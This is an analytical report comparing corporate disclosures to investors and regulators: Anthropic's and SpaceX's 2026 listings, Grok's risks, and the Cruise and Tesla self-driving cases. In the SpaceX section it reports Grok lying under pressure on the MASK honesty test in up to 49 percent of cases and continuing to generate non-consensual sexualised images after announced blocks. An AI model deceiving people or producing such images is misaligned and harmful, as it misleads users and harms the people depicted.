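Anthropic could not begin its roadshow before 10 November, 15 days after it published the prospectus. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Large investors therefore met the company's executives in a week when its products were in the news for their abilities. The executives' statements in those private meetings are the hardest of all these records to compare with the others, because companies do not have to publish the questions and answers.

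On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to DMNews, and the stock opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. The price is not evidence that investors disbelieved the warning about humanity, because it would be much the same if every buyer had believed it.

An investor choosing between Anthropic and another company can compare what each would be worth if humanity survives, because extinction would wipe out both investments. Suppose that, if humanity survives, Anthropic's shares would return 20 percent and a broad index fund 8 percent. With no chance of extinction, a dollar becomes $1.20 in Anthropic and $1.08 in the fund. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, the expected values fall to $1.08 and about $0.97, but Anthropic is still ahead by the same proportion. Someone who took the danger seriously might save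 less and spend more now, but would have no particular reason to avoid Anthropic.

Investors have reason to price in smaller disasters, which could hurt the company but leave its shareholders alive to bear the loss. Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which should lower the share price if buyers thought it likely. But nobody can isolate the effect. Quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, and there is no company with the same revenue but a more optimistic prospectus to compare. Anthropic had also been issuing such warnings for years, so investors presumably had them in mind long before October. The gap between $83 and $111.50 has more to do with how underwriters set offer prices than with the risk of catastrophe.

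Prediction markets on the company's value gave a rough signal before the shares began trading. Mowshowitz mentions a fall of about 4 percent, which he attributes to disappointing third-quarter revenue, not to anything about safety.

The share price also leaves out most of the people at risk, because those who did not buy shares had no part in setting it. According to DMNews, investors can buy the upside, but nobody can buy their way out of the downside. People who did not buy shares also had no prospectus addressed to them, which proposals for a public-risk prospectus aim to correct.

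## SpaceX's 2026 prospectus and the risks of Grok

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed on 12 June 2026, before Anthropic. By then it was also a frontier AI developer because it owned xAI, which makes the Grok models. Musk founded xAI in 2023. It bought his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business, valued at $250 billion in the deal, on 2 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 April and published it on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

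SpaceX and Anthropic sell the same kind of model and wrote for the same readers under the same strict liability, but they gave very different accounts of what such models could do to the world.

In May 2026, before SpaceX's filing was public, a group of non-profits wrote to prospective investors about the company's safety record, WIRED reported. Guidelight AI Standards, founded by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and former OpenAI policy adviser Page Hedley, helped write the letter. Encode and the Midas Project, both critics of OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, also signed it. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers, and that SpaceX might therefore face more trouble from regulators. His concern was about investors' money as well as public safety, so the prospectus is the right place to check it.

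### What SpaceX claimed for Grok

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 1 June 2026, SpaceX called Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models". Its main evidence was a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked. SpaceX said Grok had reached frontier level on this test within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported. Reaching that level faster doesn't establish that Grok was ahead of its rivals in June 2026.

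SpaceX was training Grok-5 and expected later models to grow towards "multiple trillions of parameters", the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It said this growth could bring a "step change" in reasoning. With Tesla, Musk's car company, it was also developing Macrohard, a system of autonomous agents meant to "create a fully AI-operated software company".

SpaceX put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) points out. That is not far below the annual output of the US economy. Most of the AI market, $22.7 trillion, was for business applications, and AI could earn that much only by doing a large share of the world's paid work.

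In 2025, SpaceX's AI business brought in $3.2 billion, about 17 percent of the company's revenue, and lost $6.4 billion from operations. It also took 61 percent of the company's capital spending that year and 76 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so investors were mostly paying for what the business might become.

Some of the expected revenue didn't depend on Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, almost five times what SpaceX's AI segment earned in 2025. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

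SpaceX was much less confident in the risk factors, where it wrote that the commercial value of frontier models "remains largely unproven" and acknowledged periods in which Grok's downloads and user activity had fallen. Prospectuses normally combine confidence and caution in this way, but SpaceX's caution was almost entirely about whether the technology would work well enough. It told investors far less about what could happen if the technology worked as well as the market estimate assumed.

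### The harms it described in detail

SpaceX was frank about the risks of two Grok features, the image generator's "Spicy" mode and the voice assistant's "Unhinged" mode. It presented both as giving users more flexibility and control, but warned that they brought "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation, images of people who had not consented, and harassment. Most risk factors describe events that a company can't fully control, such as storms, wars and competition, but these risks came from a product decision that SpaceX could reverse.

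SpaceX disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI to make sexual images of others without consent and sexualised images of children. It cited a large inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots, and class actions. The company said it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The Jerusalem Post (2026), carrying a Reuters report, found the same warning in the confidential April version, so SpaceX did not add it under pressure after publication.

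SpaceX had set aside roughly $530 million for probable litigation losses. Particle's *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that these losses were tied in part to complaints about Grok's images, so the amount reserved for those complaints could be much smaller than the total.

Musk had given the public a more reassuring account. After the images spread in late 2025 and early 2026, he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, while one group of researchers estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in total. Both statements can be true, because many of the reported pictures showed people in underwear or bikinis, and Musk spoke only of nudity and only of what he knew. But his denial would have misled anyone who took it as an answer to the broader complaint about sexualised images.

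xAI also announced in January that it had added measures to block sexualised images of real people. Reuters found in February that Grok still produced them, even when users said the subjects had not consented, and NBC News found more in April. In its risk factors SpaceX didn't tell investors about the January measures or how well they had worked. Shareholders learned that the company was under investigation, but they had to read the news to learn that its first attempt at a remedy had partly failed.

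SpaceX also opened the section with an unusual disclaimer. It wrote that it referred to past events "by way of example only" and made no representation about whether a listed risk had already occurred. This looks like a response to cases such as the one over Google+. A court might give the disclaimer little weight if a specific sentence misled people, since a general warning rarely corrects a half-truth.

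### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

SpaceX spent about 30 pages on the risks to its business without mentioning biological or chemical weapons. It discussed cyberattacks mostly as a threat to SpaceX itself. It also wrote that third parties had already used its AI for a long list of improper purposes, including "spear phishing and social engineering", and that AI could lead to new attack methods. It listed "AI deception" among more than a dozen concerns, without explaining it. The phrase "loss of control" appears once, in a sentence about rockets that might break up over populated land.

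xAI had treated the same subjects very differently in its safety documents. The safety framework it published in August 2025 was mainly about two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. xAI set a limit on each. Grok should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, a category meant to catch people seeking help with weapons such as pathogens. It should also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when someone puts pressure on it.

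| Danger | SpaceX to investors, June 2026 | xAI in its 2025 safety documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexualised images | A long passage naming product modes and investigations | Outside the two main categories |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not among the business risks | A limit on dangerous answers, plus test scores |
| Cyberattacks using Grok | Brief mentions in longer lists | Part of the malicious-use category |
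| Deception by the model | Two words in a list | A limit on how often the model may lie |
| Loss of control | Mentioned only for rockets | One of the two main categories |

These rules were weak. A model could lie in 49 percent of the test's cases and still pass, and xAI reported that rate for one version of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its system card until six weeks later. In the card, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 61 percent on a test of practical virology problems, on which human virologists average about 22 percent. This result is relevant to concerns about biological weapons. It doesn't mean Grok could replace a virologist, and xAI used filters to block dangerous answers, but it gave xAI evidence that the filters were important.

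Readers of the system card could learn that Grok beat experts on a virology test, while readers of the prospectus learned that it was good at general science questions and sometimes rude. Both sets of documents were public, so a diligent investor could have found the system card. But they were written for different readers, and SpaceX did not direct investors to xAI's safety rules when it described Grok's risks.

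In its risk factors, SpaceX warned investors that laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act could raise its costs, delay new systems or force it to remove features. California and New York passed their laws because legislators feared that AI could cause mass casualties and enormous damage. SpaceX did not tell investors about that danger.

SpaceX's discussion of Grok gives the most space to a harm that would normally fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. A California official who read only the catastrophic-risk summaries that SB 53 requires might learn nothing about the images that led to investigations of xAI in several countries.

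### Musk's warnings

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else who runs an AI company. In 2014 he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In 2024 he put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10 to 20 percent, and that August he backed California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken.

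None of this appeared in SpaceX's risk factors. The company did discuss threats to human survival in the opening summary, but the danger it described was living on only one planet: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." The summary presented AI as a tool for exploring space. The harm from AI that SpaceX described in that passage was "terrestrial resource depletion and instability", which it proposed to prevent by using its own rockets to move data centres into orbit.

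Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger, 10 to 25 percent, is close to Musk's. Anthropic's filing reduced its chief executive's view to a muted sentence about concerns within the organisation, and SpaceX's filing left Musk's out. The two men's beliefs therefore can't explain the difference between the filings. Anthropic has built its reputation on warning about AI, so silence would have looked strange and might have invited a lawsuit. SpaceX's customers buy launches and internet access, and few of them would have expected a passage about human extinction.

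### Whether shareholders needed to know

SpaceX has a reasonable defence. Companies must disclose material risks, meaning those that would affect a reasonable investor's decision. The image scandal had already led to lawsuits, inquiries and the loss of a market, while nobody had sued over a weapon made with Grok. The SEC's chair wants companies to list fewer remote risks, and SpaceX also had to explain its rockets, satellites and $29 billion of debt. It could also point to its catch-all warning that people might use its AI for "activities that threaten people's safety".

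This defence explains the order and length of the warnings better than it explains the silence. Materiality depends on the size of a possible loss as well as its probability. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, and AI was the largest part of its pitch to investors. If, to use an invented probability, there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an AI disaster that halved the company's value, the expected loss would be $875 million a year, more than the entire litigation reserve. A reader who thinks the probability is a hundred times smaller would get a figure of under $9 million, and could fairly call the risk immaterial. Musk's own public estimate strongly supports the opposite conclusion, although the risk of extinction is a poor basis for choosing between shares.

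SpaceX was also exposed to accidents at other companies. A disaster involving any developer's model could lead governments to restrict all developers, and SpaceX had just taken on a rival developer as a very large customer. SpaceX warned investors that some computing customers "may not be cash flow positive", but not that a safety failure could stop them from training or selling models. It could have disclosed this ordinary business risk without taking a position on whether AI could end the world.

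The concern about catastrophic risk is largely justified as a criticism of the disclosure, but it would be much weaker as a lawsuit. A plaintiff would have to identify a particular fact that SpaceX was required to disclose, and would struggle to claim that SpaceX had hidden the general danger, because Musk's warnings are so famous. xAI's specific test results would make a better case, but they were already public.

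SpaceX's shareholders may find it harder to bring any case at all. The company warned that its bylaws include "certain requirements for mandatory arbitration", which could limit the claims that shareholders can pursue. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, objected to provisions of this kind in a June letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). These provisions also affect credibility, because outsiders trust a prospectus partly on the assumption that misled buyers can go to court. If arbitration replaces class actions, a false statement in SpaceX's prospectus may cost the company less than the same statement would cost Anthropic.

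### The complaint about xAI's founders

The most concrete accusation that SpaceX omitted a fact came from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds. On 16 June, four days after the listing, it told the SEC in a letter that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. SpaceX had also left out a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government reports that SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised investors to be cautious about buying them.

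In the 1 June version, SpaceX did tell investors that "continued turnover" might hurt morale as it expanded the AI business, which implies that people had been leaving. But it also listed "leadership turnover" among the things that its projects "may" experience, although most of the founding team had already left. It described the reorganisation as "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling AI platforms". That wording suggests ordinary growth, whereas someone who rebuilds a company from its foundations has usually concluded that the first attempt failed. Of the comparisons between Musk's public statements and the prospectus, this one comes closest to an inconsistency between what different audiences were told, because both accounts describe the same business within about three months.

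SOC's accounting argument is less persuasive. It said the departures should have led SpaceX to consider impairment testing, which checks whether assets are still worth their recorded value. But Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, and companies under common control normally combine their assets at existing book value rather than the purchase price. SpaceX's total assets on 31 March were $102 billion, so the $250 billion valuation of xAI was not on its balance sheet. The departures could still have reduced the value of older assets, and SpaceX could have said whether it had checked.

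The SEC declined to comment on the letter, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to it. SOC said it was waiting for the SEC to publish its staff's comments on the filing, which would show whether the staff had asked about impairment. SpaceX must now file quarterly and annual reports, in which it must update any risk factors that change materially.

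## Cruise and Tesla: self-driving claims compared by courts and regulators

Musk spent years telling Tesla investors that fully self-driving cars were about to arrive, while Tesla's lawyers told California that the company's software only assisted a human driver. Investors sued Tesla, and others sued General Motors (GM) over its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise. Cruise had told the press that one of its cars stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but left out that the car then dragged her down the street. Judges and regulators comparing these statements could use a scale engineers had already agreed on for how far a car drives itself, which people comparing claims about chatbots don't have.

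### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels. Level 0 is an ordinary car, and a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed.

| Level | Who does the driving | Who steps in when something goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, while a person watches the road the whole time | The person, at any moment |
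| 3 | The car, in some conditions | The person, when the car asks |
| 4 | The car, within limits such as certain streets or weather | The car |
| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could drive | The car |

The exact wording of the Level 4 definition mattered in the Cruise litigation. Judge Shalina Kumar quoted it in her 28 March 2025 opinion in *Shamoon v. GM* (published by FindLaw as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). A Level 4 system must perform the entire "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and responding to objects, within the conditions its maker has set. It must also perform the "fallback", which means bringing the car to a stable stop when it can't safely continue.

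The levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work, not how well the machine drives. A car that drives itself badly on a few quiet streets can be Level 4, while a car that handles almost every road well is still Level 2 if someone has to watch it.

### What Cruise said about the crash

Cruise was a large part of GM's pitch to shareholders. It was valued at about $30 billion in early 2021, and GM projected that it could earn $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Kyle Vogt, who became Cruise's chief executive, told investors in March 2022 that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue".

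On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. This account comes from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a U.S. Attorney's Office press release about a charge that Cruise accepted. According to the investors' complaint, Vogt and other executives knew about the dragging within hours.

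| Date in October 2023 | Audience | What Cruise said or sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, morning | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play at the relevant part |
| 3, afternoon | NHTSA | A written report without the dragging, though staff also sent the full video that day |
| 3 | Press | Talking points that the car stopped at once, and a video that ended before it moved again |
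| 6 | Forbes, which asked about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged her | Nothing to add, since Cruise had "shared all pertinent information with regulators" |
| 12 | NHTSA | A second report, which did not correct the first |
| 24 | Public | A blog post that disclosed the dragging |

Cruise published the blog post the day California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits and called the cars an "unreasonable risk to public safety". GM's investors therefore learned what had happened three weeks after NHTSA received the video. Since Cruise had sent that video, it probably wasn't trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA permanently. But NHTSA had asked for a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, and Cruise twice submitted an incomplete one.

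Cruise seems to have treated California's regulators worse. The investors allege that it withheld the full video from some agencies, and they quote an administrative ruling that Cruise "misled the DMV" by withholding information.

Cruise's fines were small. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Two months later Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors will drop the charge if the company keeps to a three-year agreement that includes a safety programme and annual reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, settled for $112,500. The case could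 have led to a fine of $1.5 million, and Cruise had offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024).

Together the three penalties come to about $2.1 million, less than 0.01 percent of Cruise's 2021 valuation. The loss of trust did far more damage. Cruise lost its California permits and its leaders, recalled its whole fleet, and laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM's share price fell 2 to 5 percent on each of three occasions as the facts came out.

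### Why investors could sue over "Level 4" but not "fully driverless"

GM's shareholders sued in December 2023 over statements about how good Cruise's technology was and statements about the crash. In March 2025, Judge Kumar decided only which claims could go forward. At that stage a judge assumes that the investors' allegations are true, so she did not find that Cruise had committed fraud.

Executives had repeatedly called Cruise's cars "fully driverless". The investors said this was false because Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Kumar dismissed the claim because she thought the phrase was true in the sense investors would have understood, not because it was puffery. GM's executives had explained several times that "driverless" meant no driver in the car, Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators, and under California's rules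 it was expected to have them.

A variation on the phrase by Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, came closer to creating liability. He had said the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought an investor could reasonably take that to mean no human input at all, which was untrue. The investors' claim still failed because they had not shown that Ammann knew enough about the remote operators to be lying or reckless.

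Cruise did not write the definition of "Level 4", and the investors alleged that its cars fell short of it in two ways. First, the cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for staff to retrieve them, which suggests that they had failed to reach the safe stop that Level 4 requires as a fallback. Second, remote operators directed the cars between 2 and 4 percent of the time, for example by making them reverse or turn round. People may watch a Level 4 car remotely, but they may not do any of the driving within the car's set conditions. The remote staff could therefore make Cruise's "Level 4" claim false even though they were compatible with "fully driverless".

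Cooley (2026) discusses this part of the ruling under the heading "When Technical Jargon Cuts Against You". Kumar also dismissed the investors' claim over executives' statements that the cars were safer than human drivers, because the investors gave no figures on how human drivers perform. Without those figures, alarming stories about Cruise's cars could not prove the comparison false.

The investors also had to show scienter. They relied on Cruise's internal records for the "Level 4" claims. According to former employees, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, received monthly reports on how often remote operators stepped in, and managed the most serious safety assessments themselves. Vogt had boasted of knowing "every inch" of the technology's progress. Kumar found it "naïve" to attribute his statements to optimism. She dismissed the same claims against GM's executives, who had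 heard only general updates at board meetings.

Nobody disputed that the statements to the press about the crash were misleading, so the only question was whether Cruise had meant them to be. The best evidence on this came from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate. It found that Vogt had insisted on approving any video or media statement himself, and that he and others decided to keep to the incomplete story after learning of the dragging. Kumar also noted that Cruise had told some regulators and not others, and saw "no legitimate reason" for withholding the information.

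Pao and colleagues slightly overstate the regulatory record's role when they conclude that the court measured Cruise's public statements against it and found the gaps enough to plead both falsity and scienter. The record did help with scienter, because Cruise's selective disclosure made an innocent explanation less likely. The DMV's suspension also revealed the truth, which investors needed to tie their losses to the deception. But the falsity of "Level 4" depended on an engineering standard and employees' accounts, and the regulations helped Cruise on the "fully driverless" claim.

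Kumar's reasoning was weaker when she linked the November recall to the "Level 4" claims. Cruise had said that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. She accepted the investors' calculation that this meant 82 to 820 collisions a day and inferred that the fallback must have failed often. That many collisions would require about 8 billion miles of driving a day, roughly what all American drivers cover together. If each of the 950 cars Cruise recalled had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had such a collision between about once every three and a half months and once every three years. The stalled cars are much better evidence that the fallback failed often.

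Kumar at first let claims over Cruise's readiness to make money go ahead against every defendant, because the defence lawyers failed to challenge them in time. In February 2026 she reconsidered and dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an account by GM's own lawyers. That left Cruise and its former executives as defendants. In late May the investors asked her to certify the suit as a class action, according to Kim's *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026).

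### What Tesla told California and what Musk told investors

Cruise made large claims about its technology to everyone. Tesla made modest ones to its regulator and large ones to everyone else.

Musk had told buyers and investors several times that the feature Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving" would reach Level 5, and had missed target dates at the end of 2019 and 2020, according to Kelley Blue Book. In 2019 Tesla raised more than $2 billion after he made predictions about robotaxis. In December 2020 he said he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reported. On an earnings call in January 2021, he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

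Tesla's lawyers were corresponding with the DMV over the same months. In November 2020 they wrote that City Streets, a new part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla was selling for $10,000, would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", according to The Deep Dive. They said the software could not recognise or respond to things such as road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December, Tesla's associate general counsel wrote that "neither Autopilot", Tesla's simpler driver-assistance product, "nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", according to Carscoops. Tesla added that the software would remain Level 2 even after its full release, as Axios reported in *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

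Tesla had a good reason to insist on Level 2, because a company that tests autonomous cars in California needs a permit and must report each time a human takes over from the software. Tesla reported no takeovers for 2020, saying it had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on the state's roads. The DMV was concerned that Tesla might deploy autonomous vehicles without a permit, and had been reminding the company that it didn't have one.

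On 9 March 2021 DMV officials asked Tesla staff about Musk's forecast. Miguel Acosta, who ran the department's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in a memo that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ", referring to CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), Acosta also recorded that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and that Tesla couldn't say whether those rates would get it to Level 5 by the end of the year.

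Most of these statements are compatible, because Musk was predicting what the software would become, while the lawyers were describing its current abilities. A legal analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2021) calls the software a driver-assistance system in function and an automated driving system in aspiration, but also calls its name "very misleading". The two accounts from December 2020 are harder to reconcile. Musk was extremely confident of full autonomy within about a year, another deadline Tesla missed, while the company told the DMV that it would start testing "true autonomous features" at some unspecified future date. Tesla could have believed both only if it expected to begin testing and achieve full autonomy within the same year.

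### The DMV's case against Tesla's marketing

Tesla's advertising conflicted with the letters more directly. From May 2021, two months after Acosta's memo, Tesla's website described a system meant to handle both short and long journeys with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The website was describing, in the present tense, a product already on sale, and Tesla had told the DMV that the same software was not autonomous.

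The DMV began investigating in 2021, brought formal accusations in November 2023 and had a five-day hearing before an administrative law judge in July 2025. The judge considered surveys of what people thought a Tesla could do after seeing its marketing. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that "Autopilot" was ambiguous in a way that misled customers, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The Daily Dot quotes the judge as saying that the belief "Full Self-Driving" encouraged was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

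Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, and that the sentence about trips described its future plans. It also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek, which often criticises Tesla harshly, reports this argument with some scorn in *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026), but the complaint about delay has some basis. The DMV had written evidence in 2020 that Tesla did not consider the product autonomous, and customers kept buying it under that name for years.

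The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

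Tesla paid no fine and lost no days of sales. It still asked a Los Angeles court that month to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

Customers have struggled to get money back. The administrative judge declined to order restitution because the case had not established how much buyers had lost. In a separate lawsuit, a trial judge allowed Tesla's California customers to sue as a class, but an appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reconsider. Without a class,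 each owner would have to sue alone over a purchase of perhaps $10,000, which few would find worthwhile.

### Why Tesla's investors lost

Investors sued Tesla and Musk in 2023 over statements about self-driving going back to 2019. They pointed out that Musk had received about $39.4 billion from selling shares in that period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

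The investors appealed, and their strongest exhibits were the letters to the DMV and Acosta's memo. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), an unpublished decision of 2 December, and gave several reasons why the regulatory record did not help the investors' case.

The letters from late 2020 and March 2021 came too late to show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had never told the DMV that Musk's timeline was impossible, only that he was extrapolating and that it couldn't say whether he would be right. The judges also wrote that the statements to California "only involved City Streets", a single feature with different difficulties from motorway driving, and so did not strongly suggest that Musk knew his broader claims were false.

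The point about City Streets is the least convincing of these, because Tesla's December letter said that no feature, "whether singularly or collectively", made its cars autonomous, which covers the whole product. But this would not have helped the investors. The letter described the cars as they were at the time, and the judges did not read Musk as saying that the cars already drove themselves. He had called the software "capable of zero intervention drives" but had also mentioned that he still had to intervene.

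The judges treated at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing as opinions, and the investors had not shown that he didn't believe them. Tesla had also warned investors that the technology was complex and might not develop as quickly as planned, which the judges thought undermined the idea that it meant to deceive them. Musk sold the shares after the bad news came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. In January 2026 the panel refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

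The decision is legally sound on most points, but a shareholder weighing the phrase "highly confident" would have wanted to know that a director of the software team could not vouch for the date. Musk had no duty to disclose every internal doubt, and the investors could not prove which doubts had reached him. Kumar pointed to the same gap in proof when Cruise's lawyers cited the trial court's Tesla decision to her. Tesla's investors had not identified any document that Musk received, she wrote, whereas Cruise's had described particular reports and databases that went to Vogt and West.

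Tesla's statements to investors and regulators contrasted more sharply than Cruise's, but the investor claim against Tesla was weaker because its statements were forecasts with warnings attached. Cruise's "Level 4" statements to investors did not obviously conflict with what it told regulators, since it presented itself as driverless to them too. The investor claims over those statements went forward because the statements described cars already on the road, used a defined term, and came from people who had reports suggesting the statements were wrong.

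The DMV won against Tesla on much the same facts because it had to show that the marketing misled ordinary car buyers, but did not have to prove what Musk knew. Buyers also understood the words differently from investors. Kumar assumed that GM's investors had followed earnings calls and press reports on remote operators, so "fully driverless" was accurate to them. The administrative judge in California considered people who had seen a product name and a paragraph on a website, and for them "Full Self-Driving" was false.

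### How outsiders got hold of the records

PlainSite, a group that publishes legal records, obtained Tesla's letters and Acosta's memo from the DMV through public-records law. Such requests can be an unreliable way to get documents. In October 2020 the journalist Aarian Marshall asked the DMV for its files on the same products, and the department sent some documents but withheld others to protect legal advice and "candor" among its staff (Marshall, 2020, *California DMV + Tesla Full Self-Driving*). Acosta was responsible for deciding what to withhold. Seven months later, the public could read his own unflattering memo about Musk. Another official, or Acosta on another day, might have withheld it.

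Cruise's omission came to light because federal rules required a written report within a day of the crash, which could be compared with the video. Under a voluntary system, prosecutors would have had only a spoken summary and a video that didn't play. The investors also needed former employees to talk and the company to publish its lawyers' findings.

Investors need such records early. Under the 1995 statute that protects forecasts, a court normally postpones the exchange of evidence until it has decided whether the complaint is strong enough to continue. Investors must therefore make a strong case for fraud before they can demand internal emails, and they may have only what regulators, journalists or former staff have already made public.

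### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Outsiders would find it harder to make these comparisons for a developer of general-purpose AI. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a group like PlainSite could not obtain the equivalent of Tesla's letters if a developer sent them under that law. A separate California law does require developers to post documentation about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while xAI challenges it, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality.

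The larger difficulty is that the AI industry has nothing like the SAE levels. Pao and colleagues note that it has no standard definitions for governance and transparency terms, and that the new state laws use different ones. The nearest substitutes are the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity. A court could hold a company to such a threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic can change theirs, while Cruise could not change the SAE's definition of Level 4 after its cars failed to meet it.

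A scale for AI would also be harder to write. The SAE levels work because someone can observe whether a remote operator turned the car round. Anyone selling an AI agent that works "without human input" could be held to a similar test, by counting how often a person had to correct it or finish the job. That would cover claims about autonomy in a defined task but do little for claims about how dangerous a model is. The SAE levels don't settle whether a car is safe either.

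The scope of a claim may be easier to test than its vocabulary. Pao and colleagues give the example of a developer whose transparency report describes incident procedures for one family of models. Its chief executive then tells investors that the company has such procedures for every system built on its models. Readers can see the problem without an agreed scale. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their investor statements for words like "all" and "fully".

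They also advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, since a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, but the result is discouraging for the public. If "Level 4" can lead to a lawsuit and "fully driverless" cannot, a cautious company will choose the vaguer phrase, and people will have less to check. The reports that SB 53 requires push companies to be more specific, but a chief executive can still be vague on an earnings call.

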